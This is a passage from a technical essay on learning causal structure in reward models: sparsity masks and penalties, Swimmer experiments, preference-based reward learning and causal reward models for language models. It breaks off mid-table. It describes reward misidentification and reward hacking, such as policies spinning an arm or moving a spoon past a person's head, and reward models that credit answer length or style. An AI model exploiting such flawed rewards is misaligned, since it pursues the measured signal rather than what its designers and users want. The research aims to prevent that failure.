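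Exact copies are rare, but close copies cause the same problem. Suppose the reward has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example of the CMI test, and the wheel counter is accurate to 1 centimetre. Removing the laser raises the variance of the prediction error only from 0.01 to about 0.0101, so the laser's CMI is about 0.005. This is well below the threshold of 0.02, and the test drops both readings. If the counter were accurate only to 10 centimetres, the laser's CMI would be about 0.35, well above the threshold, and the test would keep it.

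Faithfulness rules out variables that are exact copies of each other. If the laser reading always matched the wheel count, it would be independent of the reward once the wheel count was known, even though the graph has an arrow from the laser reading to the reward. Assuming faithfulness keeps the theorems valid, but it doesn't prevent the robot from learning the wrong reward. On the polished floor, the wheel count would rise while the robot stood still, and a reward model that had kept the wheel count would reward spinning the wheels.

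Return decomposition has a version of this problem across time steps, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call *explaining away*. A network given a whole episode can often predict the return from the last few states, and so miss the earlier actions that caused it. For example, a parcel at the door is a good sign of a high return, whatever the robot did to get it there.

### Variables and states missing from the data

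Training data cannot show the effect of a variable that never changes in it. Suppose the designer adds a 5-point penalty for a broken vase to the reward signal, but the training runs take place in a corridor where the robot never touches the vase, so the vase is intact in every record. A CMI test gives the vase a score of zero, and a sparsity penalty removes the edge from the vase to the reward. The mask then has the same zero for the vase as for floor colour, even though the reward depends on the vase and not on floor colour.

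A variable that never changes can also wrongly get an edge to the reward. If the designer gives one point for every step and a power light always reads 1, a linear model without an intercept will attribute that point to the light.

More often, the variables do change, but the agent visits only some of their combinations. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, the rewards of unreachable transitions are undetermined, and a real dataset leaves many reachable ones undetermined too. GRD applies a single mask everywhere, so it extends what it found in the visited states to all the others. This helps if floor colour is irrelevant throughout the building, but if red tiles on another floor mark a stairwell where the robot loses points, the model can't use their colour to predict the loss because it has already discarded that variable.

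An agent can collect data to fill such gaps. The algorithm from Efroni and colleagues for known dynamics adds a bonus to each policy's estimated return, and the bonus is largest for policies whose visits differ most from those of past episodes. The robot would therefore try the stairwell at least until it could estimate the rewards there fairly well. Finding the policy with the highest sum of estimated return and bonus is computationally hard, so they also give a faster version that adds random errors to the reward estimates instead. GRD relies on the randomness of soft actor-critic, which is not directed toward states where the reward is uncertain. Some gaps are better left unfilled, since few designers would want a robot to break vases to learn the penalty for breaking them.

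### Hidden common causes

The assumption of no hidden confounders can easily fail when people give the rewards. Suppose customers score the deliveries. On rainy days they are in a bad mood and take off 2 points, whatever the robot does. The robot doesn't record rain, but it has a humidity sensor that reads high on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If half of all days are rainy, customers' bad moods take off an average of 1.8 points when the sensor reads high and 0.2 when it reads low.

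Humidity therefore helps to predict the reward even when every other recorded variable is known. All the methods described so far can correctly use it for prediction, but treating it as a cause of the reward would be a mistake, because drying the sensor would not improve anyone's mood. More data would only make the estimate of the 1.6-point difference more precise. In the proof's terms, the hidden rain becomes part of the noise, and the regression goes wrong because this noise is related to one of its inputs.

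If the robot recorded rain, humidity would add no further information about the score, and its arrow would disappear. If rain is not recorded, the data fit two graphs equally well, one with an arrow from humidity to the score and one with arrows from rain to both humidity and the score. Changing the humidity reading would distinguish them. The problem is less likely to arise when the reward is a formula that uses only recorded variables, as in the coded version of the delivery robot.

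### Preferring the sparsest graph

When several rewards fit the data equally well, a sparsity penalty selects one with few parents. This is often a sensible guess, because people tend to write short reward formulas and many of the false alternatives are true formulas with something added. The delivery robot's shaped reward has four parents (distance, speed and the two commands), while the original has three. The penalty would correctly select the original, so the learned reward would also be correct on the polished floor.

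The guess fails if the designer's formula is the longer one. An engineer might have followed Ng and colleagues and added a potential-based term to make training faster. The shaped reward would then be the true reward signal, and the sparsest graph would wrongly leave out speed. This mistake would not harm the policy, since both rewards have the same optimal policies, and it might even help if the dynamics changed.

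The problem is worse when one variable summarises several others. Suppose the robot earns a point at each step in which the parcel is at the door and the right way up, and a lamp on the robot lights up under exactly those conditions. The true reward has two parents, the parcel's position and its orientation. A graph with a single arrow from the lamp, which only indicates these causes, predicts every reward in training just as well. It has one fewer arrow, so it scores better under the penalty. If the lamp later gets stuck on, the reward model will reward the robot for doing nothing.

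Which reward model counts as sparsest also depends on the weights in the penalty. In Ant, GRD penalizes edges from the state to the reward but not edges from the actions. Suppose a delivery robot with the same settings has a policy that brakes whenever the door is near. Its motor commands then carry some information about its distance to the door, and the reward model can use that information without a penalty, while an edge from distance would add to the loss.

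## How strong the sparsity penalty should be

The weight λ in GRD's penalty determines how useful a variable must be to stay in the graph. A small λ might leave floor colour in the delivery robot's reward model, while a large one might remove the motor commands. Zhang and colleagues used different weights for different tasks, and on one task they measured the effect of changing one of the five weights.

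### The tipping point for an edge

For each group of edges, GRD's penalty is a weight λ times the sum of log P, where P is an edge's probability. The weight for edges from the state to the reward is λ₁.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the GRD paper, shows the effect on a single edge. Hold the other edges and both networks fixed. Let p be the edge's probability and ΔL the amount by which the prediction loss rises when the edge is missing. GRD draws its masks at random, so the edge is missing from a share 1 − p of the draws. The part of the expected loss that depends on p is then

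(1 − p)ΔL + λ log p

Its slope with respect to p is λ/p − ΔL. The slope is negative when p is above λ/ΔL, so gradient descent raises p above that threshold and lowers it below. An edge that starts at p = 0.5 therefore survives only if ΔL is more than 2λ. With λ = 0.01, three of the delivery robot's edges might turn out as follows.

| Variable | ΔL | Tipping point λ/ΔL | Edge that starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
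| Distance | 2 | 0.005 | grows |
| Command 1 | 0.015 | 0.67 | disappears |
| Floor colour | 0 | none | disappears |

The reward does depend on the first command, but too weakly for the edge to remain. The edge would have remained if it had started at 0.7.

The starting point matters because of the logarithm. With a penalty of λp, which is λ times the expected number of edges, the slope would be λ − ΔL, so an edge would become more likely whenever ΔL was more than λ, whatever its current probability. The logarithm also falls without limit as p approaches zero, so a graph with no edges always has the lowest possible loss. This is harmless for distance, because p would have to fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷ before the penalty made up for the lost accuracy, and gradient descent from one half increases p instead.

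In real training, ΔL also changes. At first the reward network hasn't learned to use any variable, so ΔL is close to zero and the penalty pushes every edge's probability down. Suppose a variable will eventually have a ΔL of 0.05, which puts its tipping point at 0.2. If its probability falls to 0.15 before the network has learned to use it, the edge will disappear anyway. The network also trains less on a variable that rarely appears in the draws. A strong penalty can therefore remove variables that are slow to learn, as well as ones that matter little.

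The right λ also depends on the units of the reward. GRD's reward loss is a squared error, so doubling every reward quadruples ΔL, and λ would have to quadruple to remove the same edges. Zhang and colleagues used a λ₁ of 10⁻⁷ for Swimmer and 10⁻⁵ for HumanoidStandup, which is 100 times larger. Returns on HumanoidStandup are roughly a thousand times larger, so squared errors could be a million times larger. Unless the code rescales the rewards, the penalty on HumanoidStandup was much weaker relative to the prediction loss, despite its larger λ₁.

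### Four weights on Swimmer

Swimmer is a simulated chain of three links in a shallow two-dimensional pool, with a motor at each of its two joints. Zhang and colleagues trained GRD on it with four values of λ₁. For each value, the table gives the average return, its spread between runs (presumably the standard deviation) and, in brackets, the density S, which is the share of state variables with an edge to the reward.

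| Training steps | λ₁ = 0 | λ₁ = 3×10⁻⁶ | λ₁ = 5×10⁻⁶ | λ₁ = 5×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 87 ± 41 (0.77) | 182 ± 103 (0.72) | 130 ± 103 (0.56) | 118 ± 100 (0.46) |
| 200,000 | 153 ± 43 (0.80) | 201 ± 109 (0.71) | 245 ± 104 (0.69) | 109 ± 107 (0.41) |
| 300,000 | 151 ± 32 (0.80) | 217 ± 108 (0.72) | 261 ± 100 (0.74) | 123 ± 103 (0.34) |
| 500,000 | 131 ± 55 (0.80) | 217 ± 100 (0.68) | 286 ± 77 (0.77) | 141 ± 93 (0.25) |
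| 800,000 | 170 ± 36 (0.77) | 229 ± 95 (0.52) | 272 ± 78 (0.75) | 152 ± 93 (0.19) |
| 1,000,000 | 159 ± 25 (0.78) | 220 ± 102 (0.50) | 262 ± 94 (0.66) | 158 ± 90 (0.17) |

A sparsity penalty of 5×10⁻⁶ gave the highest average return from 200,000 steps onwards. At the end of training, the return was almost the same with no penalty (159) as with the strongest penalty (158).

The spreads are large. If each setting had five runs, as in the paper's main experiments, the mean of 262 has a standard error of about 42, so its lead over 220 could easily be due to chance. It leads the two poor settings by about 2.4 and 1.8 standard errors. The lead over no penalty is clearer at 500,000 steps, at about 3.7 standard errors, though picking the most favorable time step in a table exaggerates such differences. Some penalty probably helped on Swimmer, but five runs are too few to show which of the two middle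 values is better.

Zhang and colleagues varied only the state-to-reward penalty, on one small task with eight state variables. They list a λ₁ of 10⁻⁷ for Swimmer, which is not one of the four values tested and is 50 times smaller than the best of them. The Swimmer graph in their appendix has an edge from every state variable to the reward, a density of 1, but no average density in the table is above 0.80. They don't explain either difference.

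A larger λ₁ didn't always produce a sparser graph. At 800,000 steps, the density was 0.52 with λ₁ = 3×10⁻⁶ and 0.75 with λ₁ = 5×10⁻⁶. This may be chance, but the policy also affects the graph because it collects the data. A robot that has learned to swim well produces episodes with a wider range of returns and movements, which could raise ΔL for many variables and keep their edges in the graph. Some of the link between density and return could therefore exist because good swimming makes graphs denser, rather than because denser graphs improve swimming.

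### Counting Swimmer's reward parents

Zhang and colleagues had no true graph for Swimmer to compare with, but the reward formula and the list of observations are public. Gym's *Swimmer*, the documentation for the library of tasks that includes version 2, gives the reward as

reward = (change in the front tip's x-position) / 0.04 − 0.0001 × (torque₁² + torque₂²)

where 0.04 is the length of a step in seconds. The eight observations are the angle of the front link, the angles of the two joints, the tip's velocity along x and y, and three angular velocities.

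The x-position is not among them, so the task's designers had in effect already applied a mask by hand. According to Gym, the task leaves out the two position coordinates because the reward is calculated from them. Farama Foundation's *Swimmer*, the documentation for the current version, adds that leaving out position can encourage policies that behave the same wherever the robot is.

How many of the eight observations are reward parents depends on how strictly one counts.

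| What counts as a parent | Parents among the eight | Density S |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that appear in the formula | none | 0 |
| Variables needed for a good prediction | velocity along x | 0.125 |
| Variables with any effect on the reward | probably all eight | 1 |

The last row follows the definition of a reward parent most closely. As in recent versions of Reacher, the robot moves before the task calculates the reward. As it moves, its velocity changes because of water friction on each link, which depends on the link's orientation and speed. Changing any of the eight variables while holding the others fixed should therefore change the distance covered, at least slightly. Zhang and colleagues interpret their graph with all eight edges the same way.

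However, velocity along x would be enough to predict returns almost perfectly. The forward part of the reward is the average velocity during a step. If velocity changes steadily within each step, this average is halfway between the starting and ending velocities. A model that uses only the starting velocities makes a small error at each step, but most of the errors cancel in the total because the end of one step is the start of the next. The remaining error is half the difference between the episode's first and last velocities. If the robot starts at rest and finishes at 0.4 metres per second, the error is 0.2 on a return of about 262. GRD learns only from totals, and the other seven observed variables improve the prediction of the total very little.

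The torques are formally parents of the reward too, but the reward's penalty on them never exceeds 0.0002 per step, or 0.2 over an episode of 1,000 steps. GRD more likely kept them because they directly affect the robot's movement during the step. The tiny weight of the sparsity penalty on their edges also made them easier to keep.

The best-performing setting had a final density of 0.66, or about five of the eight variables. This is fewer than the strict definition gives but more than a good prediction needs. The setting without a penalty came closest to the strict count and had one of the two lowest final returns.

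### Did the sparsest graph miss the goal?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that with the strongest penalty, GRD uses too few state variables to predict the rewards, so it "can not reflect the true goal of the agent" and the policy learns from misleading rewards. They also suggest that a weak penalty lets in redundant variables that harm learning. The "true goal" here can only be the reward signal, since the experiment doesn't measure anything else a designer might have wanted.

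The explanation would be right if the sparsest graphs had lost velocity along x. These graphs had a density of 0.17, or 1.4 variables on average, so some runs may have kept velocity along x while others lost it, which would also fit the spread of 90 between runs. But a run that kept it could have predicted the rewards well from that variable alone. Zhang and colleagues don't report which variables the graphs kept in this experiment or how accurately the models predicted step rewards, so we can't tell how often this happened.

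Two patterns in the table don't fit the explanation well. With the strongest penalty, the average return rose from 109 to 158 between 200,000 and 1,000,000 steps, while the density fell from 0.41 to 0.17. More training could account for the rise, but losing variables evidently didn't stop the policy from improving. The largest gap in return at 500,000 steps, 286 against 131, is between two settings with nearly the same density, 0.77 and 0.80. The number of variables can't explain that gap, but which variables were kept might, since there are 28 ways to keep six variables out of eight.

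The penalty λ₁ affects the policy's input as well as the reward it learns from, because GRD's policy receives only the reward parents and the variables with an arrow to one of them. If a run lost every edge to the reward, its policy would receive only zeros and would have to swim without any information about its joints. The missing inputs could then cause a low return even if the reward model were adequate. Repeating the experiment with a policy that receives the whole state would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues trained such a policy for their main comparison but, as far as the paper describes, not with the different penalties.

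Extra variables could also raise returns even if the true reward does not depend on them. A stroke of the joints pushes the robot forward over the next few steps, so a reward model that gives credit for joint movement rewards the stroke a little early. This could make the policy easier to train, much as potential-based reward shaping does. Without a sparsity penalty, the probabilities of edges that barely affect the prediction can stay near one half, and the reward network has to keep adapting as those inputs come and go. A moderate penalty might help mainly by settling which edges are included.

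The most direct test would be to fix the mask by hand. An engineer could train one set of policies with velocity along x as the only reward parent and another with all eight variables as parents, giving both sets the full state as input. If the first set did as well as the second, the poor results of the sparsest learned graphs would have to come from dropping the wrong variable or from the policy's missing inputs, rather than from sparsity itself.

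### Correlations that a penalty can and cannot remove

Other researchers use sparsity penalties to make policies robust. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied spurious correlations between parts of the state. In their main example, a self-driving car trains where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Brightness and traffic don't affect each other, but both depend on the time of day. A policy that learned to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road may fail when a special event fills the streets at night.

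Ding and colleagues' system learns a graph linking the current state and action to the next state and the reward. The training loss is the squared error of both predictions plus λ‖G‖, where G is the graph's matrix of zeros and ones and ‖G‖ is a norm, which in the simplest case counts the edges. They say the penalty is important because it forces the model to drop unnecessary inputs. The system also replaces one variable at a time in the recorded states with a value from another record, and uses the learned model to predict what would follow. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

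The experiments used eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which correlations changed from training to testing. Scores are relative to ordinary soft actor-critic before the change. In the task with brightness and traffic, soft actor-critic fell to 0.56, while the new system scored 0.99. In a task where a robot arm opens a door, soft actor-critic scored 0.08 and the new system scored 0.61.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether sparsity alone could explain this. They penalized the size of the weights in the first layer of soft actor-critic's networks, without a graph or altered data. The penalty helped when a relevant variable was correlated with an irrelevant one, such as traffic with brightness, but not when both variables were relevant, such as the positions of the door and its handle. The policy needs both positions, so no penalty should remove either, and the misleading correlation between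 them stays in the data however large λ is.

Removing the graph from the full system cut its score from 1.02 to 0.51 on one driving task and from 1.04 to 0.87 on another. This shows that the graph was useful, but not how much the penalty contributed, because the comparison removed the learned edges and the penalty together.

### Are control tasks sparse?

A sparsity penalty works best if the true graph has few edges. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is true of the dynamics in eight common simulated robot tasks. They used a version of MuJoCo that can calculate how much a tiny change in each variable's present value changes each variable's next value. If this number is zero in every state, there is no edge between the two variables. They collected a million steps per task from trained policies (see their appendix).

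| Task | State variables | State-to-state effects that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| ReacherHard | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 (six links) | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) |
| CheetahRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| WalkerRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| Four other tasks | 4 to 8 | none |

No effect of an action on a state variable was always zero in any task.

The few zeros seem to come from horizontal position, which doesn't affect how a robot's body moves. A running robot's horizontal position should affect only its own next value and none of the other 17 variables, which matches the 17 zeros for the cheetah and the walker. A swimmer has two such coordinates, and each should leave 15 other variables unaffected, which gives 30 zeros. If this is right, every other variable in the six-link swimmer affects every variable, including the position from which Gym's Swimmer calculates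 its reward. This supports the strict count of eight parents for the three-link version.

The study examined only how states change, not rewards, which can depend on just one variable even if the dynamics are dense. But if the dynamics are so dense that almost every variable affects almost every other within a step, then almost every variable is a reward ancestor, and an accurate mask would remove hardly anything from the input to GRD's policy.

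GRD's results on Ant look different, because about 98% of the edges between state variables had a low probability after 10,000 steps. Most of that is due to the 84 unused dimensions, which measure contact forces. Gym's documentation mentions reports that these forces were always zero in some software versions. Masking an input that is always zero changes nothing, so its ΔL is exactly zero and any penalty will remove it. The other 27 dimensions have 729 possible edges between them, about 6% of the total. If these dimensions are as densely connected as the robots in the 2025 study, the 2% of edges that remained likely could have included at most about a third of the true ones.

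The study counts any effect larger than 10⁻¹² as an edge, so many edges may be too weak to matter, and a model without them could predict very well. The results therefore don't show that sparsity penalties make predictions worse. Pandaram and colleagues separately tested whether they do by training ordinary neural networks to predict the next state. A penalty on the size of all the effects made the networks sparser but less accurate. A penalty only on the effects that were truly zero also made them sparser and did not reduce accuracy, but to use it, an engineer would already have to know which effects are zero.

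### Masks that depend on the state

Many effects in the same study were zero only some of the time. Every variable affected every other while a robot finger pushed an object, but half of the effects were zero when the finger wasn't touching it. In another task, where a ball hangs from a cup by a string, more effects were zero while the string was slack. These patterns usually lasted for several steps and then changed abruptly.

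Rewards can also depend on a variable only in some states. Suppose the delivery robot loses points for moving fast, but only while a person is in the corridor. Speed is then a reward parent only when someone is there, but a fixed mask has to keep it in every state or drop it in every state. Keeping it is acceptable, because the reward network can learn to ignore speed when the corridor is empty, although it needs more data to do so. Dropping it would leave the reward model unable to detect the danger, just as dropping floor colour left it unable to detect the stairwell.

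A penalty could drop speed for the same reason that CBM's test can miss a rare effect. If speed matters in a share q of the steps and leaving it out raises the loss by D on average in those steps, then ΔL is qD in a model that trains on step rewards. An edge that starts at one half survives only if D is above the tipping point of 2λ/q. With λ at 0.01 and a person in the corridor in one step out of 200, D has to exceed 4. For a variable that mattered in every step, D would only have to exceed 0.02. A penalty on a fixed mask is therefore most likely to drop variables that rarely matter, and some of these, like speed here, concern accidents.

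A mask can instead depend on the state. *SPARTAN* (Lei and Schölkopf, 2024) used a transformer, a network that passes information between units called tokens, with one token for each object. A sparsity penalty on the connections between tokens gave a different graph for each situation. The model adapted to changed dynamics from fewer examples than earlier models and was robust when irrelevant objects disappeared. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds on the same design. At each layer, the network uses the current state to calculate a probability for every connection, then draws a zero or a one. Because information can travel through several layers, the penalty applies to the number of paths between two tokens, so it also covers a variable's indirect influence through other variables.

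Both systems predict how states change, so they would need adapting for rewards. A separate graph for every state is also harder to check. An engineer could read the delivery robot's fixed mask in a few seconds, but with separate graphs would have to know to check the states where somebody is in the corridor to find out that speed matters there.

### Choosing the weight

The simplest way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest return, as was done for one penalty in the Swimmer experiment. Tuning all five of GRD's penalties this way would take a lot of compute, since four values for each make 1,024 combinations, and five runs of each combination make 5,120 runs. This method also selects for performance, and the Swimmer results suggest that the best-performing graph need not be the true one.

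*CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021), a master's thesis about learning sparse models from images, replaced the fixed weight with a target for the model's accuracy. Methods of this kind look for the graph with the fewest edges that still meets the target, adjusting the weight on prediction error during the search. They raise this weight when the error is too high, which allows edges to return, and remove more edges when the error is lower than the target requires.

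A target error is easier to interpret than a λ of 5×10⁻⁶ because it can be in the same units as the reward, but it can also remove weak parents. Suppose the delivery robot's designer accepts a typical error of 0.1 points per step. If both motor commands vary evenly between −1 and 1, the penalty for motor effort varies by only about 0.04 points around its average. A model could replace that penalty with a constant and still meet the target, so the sparsest acceptable graph would have distance as the reward's only parent. The model would fit the training data acceptably, but a policy trained on its predictions would not be penalized for using more motor effort.

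## When the reward is learned from human choices

The methods so far start from a reward already expressed in numbers. People can often tell which of two deliveries went better even when they can't write a formula for it. In *preference-based reward learning*, a person compares pairs of recorded runs and picks the better one in each pair, and a reward model is fitted to those choices. The learned reward can then account for the vase in the delivery robot example, even if nobody thought of writing a penalty for breaking it. A person who watches one robot steer past the vase and another knock it over can choose the careful one.

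### From choices to rewards

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over run A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose run A has a coded return of −6.6 and leaves the vase intact, while run B is faster and has a coded return of −5.6 but breaks the vase. A reward model with only the coded terms gives a probability of about 0.27 that the person chooses A. A model that also subtracts 5 for a broken vase lowers B's return to −10.6 and raises that probability to about 0.98. If the person chooses A, the training loss, −log P, is about 1.31 without the vase penalty and 0.02 with it, so reducing the loss favours the penalty.

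The loss depends only on how well the model predicts choices, so a feature can also get a nonzero weight just because it correlates with what people like. For the delivery robot, that feature could again be floor colour, because the robot spends more steps on blue tiles in runs where it reaches the door sooner. A robot trained with this reward model could park on any blue floor in the building.

### High predicted reward, low true reward

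*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. The researchers used simulated tasks with known reward functions, which let them generate the choices automatically and score the trained policies. Besides Reacher, the main tasks were Feeding, in which a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and Itch Scratching, in which the robot scratches a spot on the person's arm.

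They recorded runs of an expert policy that took random actions from 0% to 100% of the time. The largest dataset compared every pair among 324 runs, for a total of 52,326 choices. They fitted a small neural network to the choices and trained a policy on its predicted rewards for a million steps, with three random seeds. The last three columns below list the result for the policy trained on the learned reward first, then the result for the one trained on the true reward.

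| Task | New choices predicted correctly | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The policies trained on the learned rewards did badly, yet they earned more of the learned reward than the successful policies did. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the error was in the reward model.

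In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High joint velocity was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the model gave it a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recorded runs, where velocities were moderate. But the policy could raise the velocity far beyond anything in the recordings, and at those speeds the velocity term added more reward than reaching the target did.

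The feeding task failed differently, because nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller *signed* gap between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then on behind the person's head. A correct mask would not have prevented this, because the gap is a reward parent and the model learned the wrong function of it.

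### Distractors, noise and missing variables

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Reacher's inputs included eight variables that don't affect the reward, such as joint angles and velocities. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as they left more of them in. Removing the irrelevant variables didn't help in Feeding, because the main error there involved a relevant variable.

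They also simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better run, one gave less weight to early steps, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one made a mistake 10% of the time. Accuracy on new choices stayed high, but the policies got much worse. With the probabilistic rater, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, the reward models predicted new choices at least as well as models trained on perfect labels but led to far worse policies. An engineer could therefore easily choose a bad reward model by relying on test accuracy.

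Another experiment hid the variables that describe the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing them. A policy trained on a reward learned without them succeeded 4% of the time, because it spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A reward learned with the food variables gave 97% success, well above the 60% in the table, probably because this reward network was larger. The reward here needed variables that the policy could do without, unlike in the delivery robot example, where the policy needed more variables than the reward.

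Increasing the data from 780 choices to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. Reacher's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though its success rate rose. Neither fifty rounds of adding comparisons with the newly trained policy's own runs nor a penalty for straying from the recorded states solved the problem.

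Results on Itch Scratching improved a great deal when Tien and colleagues added a variable indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The network could in principle have computed this from contact, movement and force, but it did not learn to. This supports Qu and colleagues' argument for constructing meaningful measures instead of only selecting raw ones. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the reward depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which is among the inputs. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward ranked the policies in roughly the right order.

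### Choosing which recordings to compare

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) looked for ways to reduce reward confusion when the recordings are fixed and only the questions to the rater can change. They built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success, and a confused reward model will reward standing still anywhere. In the others, the goal is usually in one place during training, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow.

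The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of runs. To add a run, it picks the one whose rank it estimates would most reduce the uncertainty in the reward network's weights, then asks the rater a few questions to find its place in the list. That place determines the preference between the new run and every other run on the list. Placing a run in a list of fifteen takes about four questions and yields fifteen preferences.

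With the same number of questions, IMPEC had an average return of 17.7 on the Lava task, compared with 8.7 for randomly chosen pairs. On a version of the task in which the goal moves, the averages were 7.2 and 3.5. There was almost no difference on two other tasks. With five seeds per task, only the result for the moving goal was clearly significant (p = 0.01). In a separate comparison with 25 runs of each method, IMPEC failed twice and random pairs failed six times, which is encouraging but could be chance.

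Random pairs became as consistent as IMPEC when Chen and colleagues raised their number to 1,500. More data helped, presumably because some recorded runs stopped away from the goal and a larger sample was more likely to include them. If no recorded run did that, neither method could learn that still water is irrelevant. IMPEC may also be sensitive to raters' mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace a run and create several wrong preferences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and kept the noise in their experiments fairly low.

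### Length and style in language models

Developers of language models use the same method to train on human judgements of written answers. The reward model receives a prompt and an answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. But the text has no named variables for a mask to select from. A language model turns it into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that mixes together information about correctness, length and tone. A causal method therefore has to both learn the variables and decide which ones matter.

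In the standard causal account, some features of an answer, such as correctness, cause people to prefer it. Others, such as length, a polished style or agreement with the user, only tend to accompany those causes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates one way a reward model can give weight to length even though the rater judges only content. The model receives a noisy measurement of content but an exact measurement of length.

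For example, suppose the preference is 2 × content, and the content measurement and the length each equal the content plus independent noise. If content and both noises have a variance of 1, the best prediction of the preference is ⅔ × measurement + ⅔ × length. Padding an answer by three units then adds 2 points of predicted reward but nothing the rater values. Before fitting the reward, the paper's remedy removes the parts of the measurement and the preference that length can predict, which brings length's weight to about zero. This requires knowing beforehand that length is the feature to remove.

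### CausalRM

CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't need anyone to name the spurious feature. An encoder splits the embedding into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and only the causal part feeds into the reward. With the published settings, the encoder minimises

choice loss + 0.001 × (information penalties + reconstruction loss) − 0.05 × adversary's loss

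- The *choice loss* is the Bradley-Terry loss on the predicted rewards.
- The two *information penalties*, one for each part, keep the parts close to random noise, which limits how much they can store about the text.
- The *reconstruction loss* is the error in rebuilding the original embedding from the two parts together.
- The *adversary* is a small network that learns to predict the choices from the non-causal part. The minus sign means that the encoder changes in whatever direction makes these predictions worse.

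Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematical solutions and on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements of dialogue. They compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM adds a loss for separating good answers from bad ones in the embedding, and InfoRM passes the whole embedding through one information bottleneck. All figures are percentages, and "new" means datasets other than the one used for training.

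| Test | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics choices predicted | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Same, new datasets | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue choices predicted | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Same, new datasets | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Trained policy's mathematics answers correct | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
| Same, new datasets | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |
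| Dialogue choices predicted, misleading opening phrase | 59.2 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Reward falls when a correct final answer becomes wrong | 65.0 | 70.1 | 29.1 | 86.1 |

The gains in predicting choices are small but consistent. InfoRM's policy did so badly in mathematics because it often failed to give the final answer in the required format, so CausalRM's lead over GoalRM is a better measure of CausalRM's value than its lead over InfoRM.

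The last row is the most direct evidence that CausalRM relies on the right feature. Yang and colleagues edited only the final answer of a solution and checked whether the reward changed in the right direction. They also grouped solutions by length and compared the average reward of each group. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods set up to ignore length.

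### Raters who write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, examine how developers collect the choices. They treat the prompt and the two answers like the treatment in a medical trial, and the rater's choice like the outcome. Recorded choices can predict what people would choose between other answers if no hidden factor affects both which texts raters see and what they choose, and every combination of the relevant features can occur.

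Ordinary data collection can break both conditions. A doctor who tests a chatbot tends to write specialised prompts, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Complete answers are rarely short, so the data contain few choices that show whether people prefer completeness or brevity.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such correlations on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following, so neither feature was spurious. They trained the reward models on only the text and the choices. As the correlation between the two features in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on test pairs similar to the training pairs. It fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed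 instructions better.

The model can learn how to weigh one feature against the other only from these opposing pairs. If the features are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. That share is 50% at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

Their second experiment gave raters one of two objectives, helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often a rater's prompts matched that objective. The simplest of three models received the objective as an extra input. A "multihead" model computed one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that predicts the rater's objective from the shared representation, with the loss

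choice loss − λ × loss of the objective predictor

and λ set to 1. Minimising this over the shared representation removes clues to the objective and, with them, the type of prompt. The table gives accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a harmlessness rater judging answers to an ordinary request for help.

| Training prompts that match the rater's objective | Simplest model | Multihead | Adversarial |
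|---|---|---|---|
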